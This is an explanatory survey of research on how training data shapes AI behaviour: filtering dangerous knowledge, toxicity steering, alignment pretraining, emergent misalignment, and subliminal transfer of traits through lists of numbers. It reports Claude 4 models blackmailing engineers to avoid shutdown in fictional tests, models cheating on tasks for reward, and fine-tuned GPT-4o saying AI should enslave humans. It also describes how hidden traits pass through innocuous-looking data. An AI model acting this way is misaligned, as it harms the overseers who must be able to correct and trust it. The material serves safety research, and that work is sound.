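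Later work found related abilities. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on examples of insecure code could describe its own code as insecure without being told. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes evidence that models learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when other training data support the reliable sources' claims. A model might therefore learn less from false documents that a developer adds to cover a gap. This could be another reason why false biology documents added so little to the effect of filtering in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, but nobody has tested it.

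Inference can fill a gap only if the remaining text determines the answer. The distances determine which city is hidden, but nothing in the hospital log determines how patients with severe illness would do on drug B. In mathematics, new results follow from known ones, so a model may be able to derive a result that is missing from its training text. Weapons-related biology probably lies between these cases, because some steps follow from published chemistry while others require new laboratory measurements.

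To hide the identity of City 50337, a developer would have to delete the distances too, even though distances between cities are harmless and useful. A filter has to remove more harmless text when the model is better at inference.

### Wei and O'Brien on the cost of filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained in early 2026 why the company had decided not to rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that if a model knows little about a dangerous topic, it doesn't matter much whether somebody tricks it into answering or steals its weights.

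But removing only text directly about such weapons had fairly small effects on models' abilities. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei thought effective filtering would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that models became much less useful for science. Anthropic wasn't sure the lower risk would be worth that loss. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools instead of relying on memory. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers, because it can update them when new attacks appear.

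Wei gave no figures. Chen and colleagues reported a drop of under three percentage points in 2025, which fits the description of a small effect, although they presented it more favourably. Casper and colleagues also conclude from published studies that filtering out whole scientific fields appears to give more durable protection than filtering out niche topics.

Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but replied that it left out details readers needed to judge it. Wei did not say how much the model's dangerous abilities fell compared with its harmless knowledge of related topics, or whether the filter was a simple word list or a series of classifiers. It was also unclear whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

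O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with. In O'Brien's project, adding extra general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless biology knowledge. If Anthropic deleted documents without replacing them, some of the damage Wei described may have been avoidable. Replacement text can't help, though, when the harmless knowledge itself makes the dangerous inference possible.

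The two also differ on who needs the removed knowledge. O'Brien suggested training a model on filtered text and then making two versions. One would go to more than 99% of users. The other would be trained further on the removed material and go only to registered users, such as biologists. This would avoid much of the harm to research if few people need the sensitive knowledge, but it wouldn't help much if many ordinary research questions require it.

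Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a cheaper alternative to making two versions of a model, developed with the company AE Studio. Like the method of Shilov and colleagues, it confines what the model learns from sensitive text to neurons that developers can later delete, but it gives each subject its own group of neurons. With four subjects, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models, because each group can be kept or deleted.

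For models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering, and the removed knowledge was about as hard to restore. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. The researchers warn that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither this method nor filtering can separate them.

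Filtering is harder to justify when a model has tools, because the model can use them to find and read dangerous passages. Its developer therefore needs another safeguard. If that safeguard works, it should also stop the model from using dangerous material it remembers from training, which seems to make the filter redundant. This argument is fairly strong for a company that runs the model on its own servers, though the filter still helps if the other safeguard fails. The argument doesn't work for open-weight models, because users can switch off the other safeguard. O'Brien made this point in reply to Wei.

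By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become more doubtful about filtering for open-weight models too. *Deep Ignorance* had argued that a model adds little for someone who can already find the right passage. O'Brien now thinks this argument relied too much on the chatbots of 2025, since agents can greatly speed up the work of people who already have the skills. O'Brien still considers filtering useful, but wants developers to invest in models that resist learning the removed subject or reasoning about it from a prompt.

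### Toxic text can make toxicity easier to suppress

Preventing a model from learning a fact is different from making it behave well. Without further training, a model pretrained on no abusive text produces less of it. But developers nearly always train a model further after pretraining, and that training may work better if the model has a clear internal representation of what to avoid.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with language models of 1 billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, so that these made up 0% to 25% of the total. They tried several ways to reduce toxicity. One was steering, which finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to toxic text and pushes the activity the other way as the model writes.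 The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for responses to prompts from a standard test.

| Method of control | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model when no control was applied, but less toxic under every kind of control in the table. Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses showed the same pattern, but the difference was under two points. When the training data contained more than 10% toxic text, toxicity under steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model.

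Strong steering also damages ordinary writing, so a fair comparison has to include that damage. It raised the clean model's loss on general web text from 2.60 to 2.88. With only weak steering, the model trained on toxic text was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model and had a lower loss, 2.65.

The researchers' explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that represent many concepts overlap. They measure overlap as the absolute value of the dot product of two directions of length one. If toxicity and some harmless concept overlap by 0.8, pushing the network's activity one unit away from toxicity also shifts it 0.8 units along the harmless concept. In a very small network trained on artificial sequences, the directions for rare patterns overlapped more with others, and this overlap fell when the researchers added examples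 of those patterns. In the language models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from internal activity slightly more accurately when the training set included 4chan.

One drawback for an open-weight model is that anyone who downloads it can turn the steering off, leaving the version that scores 49.5 instead of 41.4. The approach suits a developer who keeps control of the model, as long as the control works.

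Developers can also keep bad text but change how it appears. In earlier methods, they label each passage with its toxicity, then ask the model for non-toxic text when it is in use. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, two such methods reduced toxicity to 22.0 and 19.0, a large improvement on clean data alone but slightly worse than weak steering with 10% toxic text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites another example, the work on safety pretraining by Maini and colleagues (2025), which uses paraphrasing to put undesirable text in context. A model can then learn what the behaviour is and, from the surrounding text, that it is undesirable.

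### Stories about well-behaved AI

The web also contains a lot of text about AI, including novels in which machines turn on people and research papers about how this could happen. A model acting as an AI assistant might draw on this text to predict what such an assistant would do. Researchers call this worry self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing aims the system's developers did not intend.

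*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a word-based filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text, including most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in difficult situations. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. All four models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The table shows how often they chose the bad one.

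| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. The researchers point out that the good documents often show an AI considering the bad action before rejecting it. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI behaving well or badly in such situations.

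The "other scenarios" matter because they had no artificial documents written about them. Each of the remaining scenarios had thousands, so a low score on those could mean only that the model had read the answer. The same improvement on the other scenarios shows that it learned something broader. But a model that picks at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the 45% for ordinary text is weak evidence that reading about AI had taught that model to misbehave. It may have had little preference either way.

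All four models had the same further training, which included examples of safe responses. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose earlier training had included good examples. The model whose earlier training had included extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, much as training on toxic text had made toxicity easier to suppress. Training on the good examples lowered the average score across tests of general ability by two to four points.

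OpenAI tried the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of its o4-mini, and reported in March 2026 that the effect mostly disappeared. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about good AI behaviour, one on a similar amount about bad behaviour, and one on neither. They then used reinforcement learning to train all three to solve mathematics and programming problems, with no safety training.

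On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the three copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. In realistic conversations, the copy trained on good behaviour and the copy trained on bad behaviour scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tasks that involved using tools, average scores did not differ significantly. One possible explanation, which the researchers offer only as a guess, is that training on either kind of behaviour makes the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good conduct faster.

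### A gap in Claude's safety training

Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own safety data. In fictional tests, some of its Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to the fact that nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations, while the tests had the model act on its own with tools. They think that in situations the safety data didn't cover, the model acted as pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to act in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

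The researchers tried to fill the gap by training a model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests. The AI behaved well in every example, but this training reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

Another dataset, less similar to the test, contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader check of its conduct. Training on scenarios that resemble the test may improve little beyond the test result.

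Anthropic has written a constitution describing the character it wants Claude to have. Training on documents about it and stories of admirable AI systems also helped, lowering the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, unlike most of the effect in OpenAI's experiment. Anthropic's documents described a particular character in detail, while OpenAI's showed unrelated fictional systems. The later training and the tests also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

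### When the examples fit two motives

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of training in an invented world where they controlled all the relevant data. A model had to choose which of five crews to send on a trading run, either by picking the cheapest to maximise profit or by following a charter with seven rules. The researchers first trained models on 190 million tokens of documents in which dispatchers act on one of these motives. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples where both motives led to the same choice.

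The examples fit more than one motive, just as the hospital log fits several models of drug B's effect equally well. The earlier documents largely determined which motive each model followed. When the researchers tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

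But replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut charter-following from 90% to 13%. The reverse change cut profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. These small changes could have large effects because the other 8,028 examples fitted both motives. The only fine-tuning examples that distinguished the motives all favoured the same one. Still, the results mean that background reading sets a model's conduct only until a little direct evidence contradicts it, and real training sets are likely to contain some mistaken examples.

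After the model began to seek profit, it still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values would therefore have missed the change.

Models followed rules much less reliably when fine-tuning didn't demonstrate them. The researchers fine-tuned models on choices that clearly followed the charter but involved only five of its seven rules. Models followed these five almost perfectly, with or without the earlier documents. For the other two rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. This is a serious weakness because developers hope to use such documents for situations they can't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues caution that leading companies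 may use better methods than the public ones copied in the study.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can change its behavior on many others. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, up from none before. It gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

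The fine-tuning data contained nothing about those other topics, so a model that treated each subject separately, as a table of situations and actions does, would have answered them as before. This model seems to have generalised from the code to the kind of assistant that writes such code. Harmless behaviour can generalise too. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Betley and colleagues also trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to act as if it lived in the 19th century.

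Other training can change how a model generalises. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model learned to cheat on tasks to earn rewards and became more broadly misaligned. When its earlier training included documents that separated this kind of cheating from bad character, the broader misalignment disappeared. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned on tasks where it acted on its own.

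Training a model on documents about good AI systems may not be enough to give it this protection. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment. The documents in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments addressed the specific inference that caused the problem, which is hard to do when nobody has noticed the problem yet.

These results matter for filtering because a developer who removes examples of one bad behaviour from a dataset may leave in examples of others that lead to it. A set of insecure programming examples could contain no hostile text and still make a model hostile. Screening for security flaws would catch that set, but developers know to screen for them only because researchers have found what training on insecure code can do.

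### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Training data can pass on a trait that isn't visible in the data. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any response that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

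Such lists contain nothing that a filter based on meaning could detect. But Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same base model or closely matched ones.

A simple linear model suggests why the starting point matters. Suppose the student's output for an input x is w·x, where w is its list of weights. The teacher began with the same weights and acquired its trait through training that changed them by d, so its output is (w + d)·x. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

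η(d·x)x,

where η is the size of the step. The part of this change that lies along d is proportional to (d·x)², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the trait or leaves it no further away. If the student starts from different weights, the step also corrects differences that have nothing to do with the trait, and it can move the student either way along d.

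Developers often train new models on text from earlier ones, so a shared starting point is realistic. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a related result for a more serious trait, misalignment. Fine-tuning had made a version of GPT-4.1 misaligned, and training the original model on that version's descriptions of itself made the original misaligned too. But those descriptions differed noticeably from normal ones, so a careful reader might have spotted something wrong.

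Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is fragile and depends on how developers fine-tune the model. The experiments on open models had used LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was weak when this addition was very small or very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They saw no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

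The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of each conversation. In one experiment, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the standard opening instruction used in training, but in only 12.9% without that instruction. Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to spread a trait, but a developer who tests a model under different instructions could miss a trait that appears in ordinary use.
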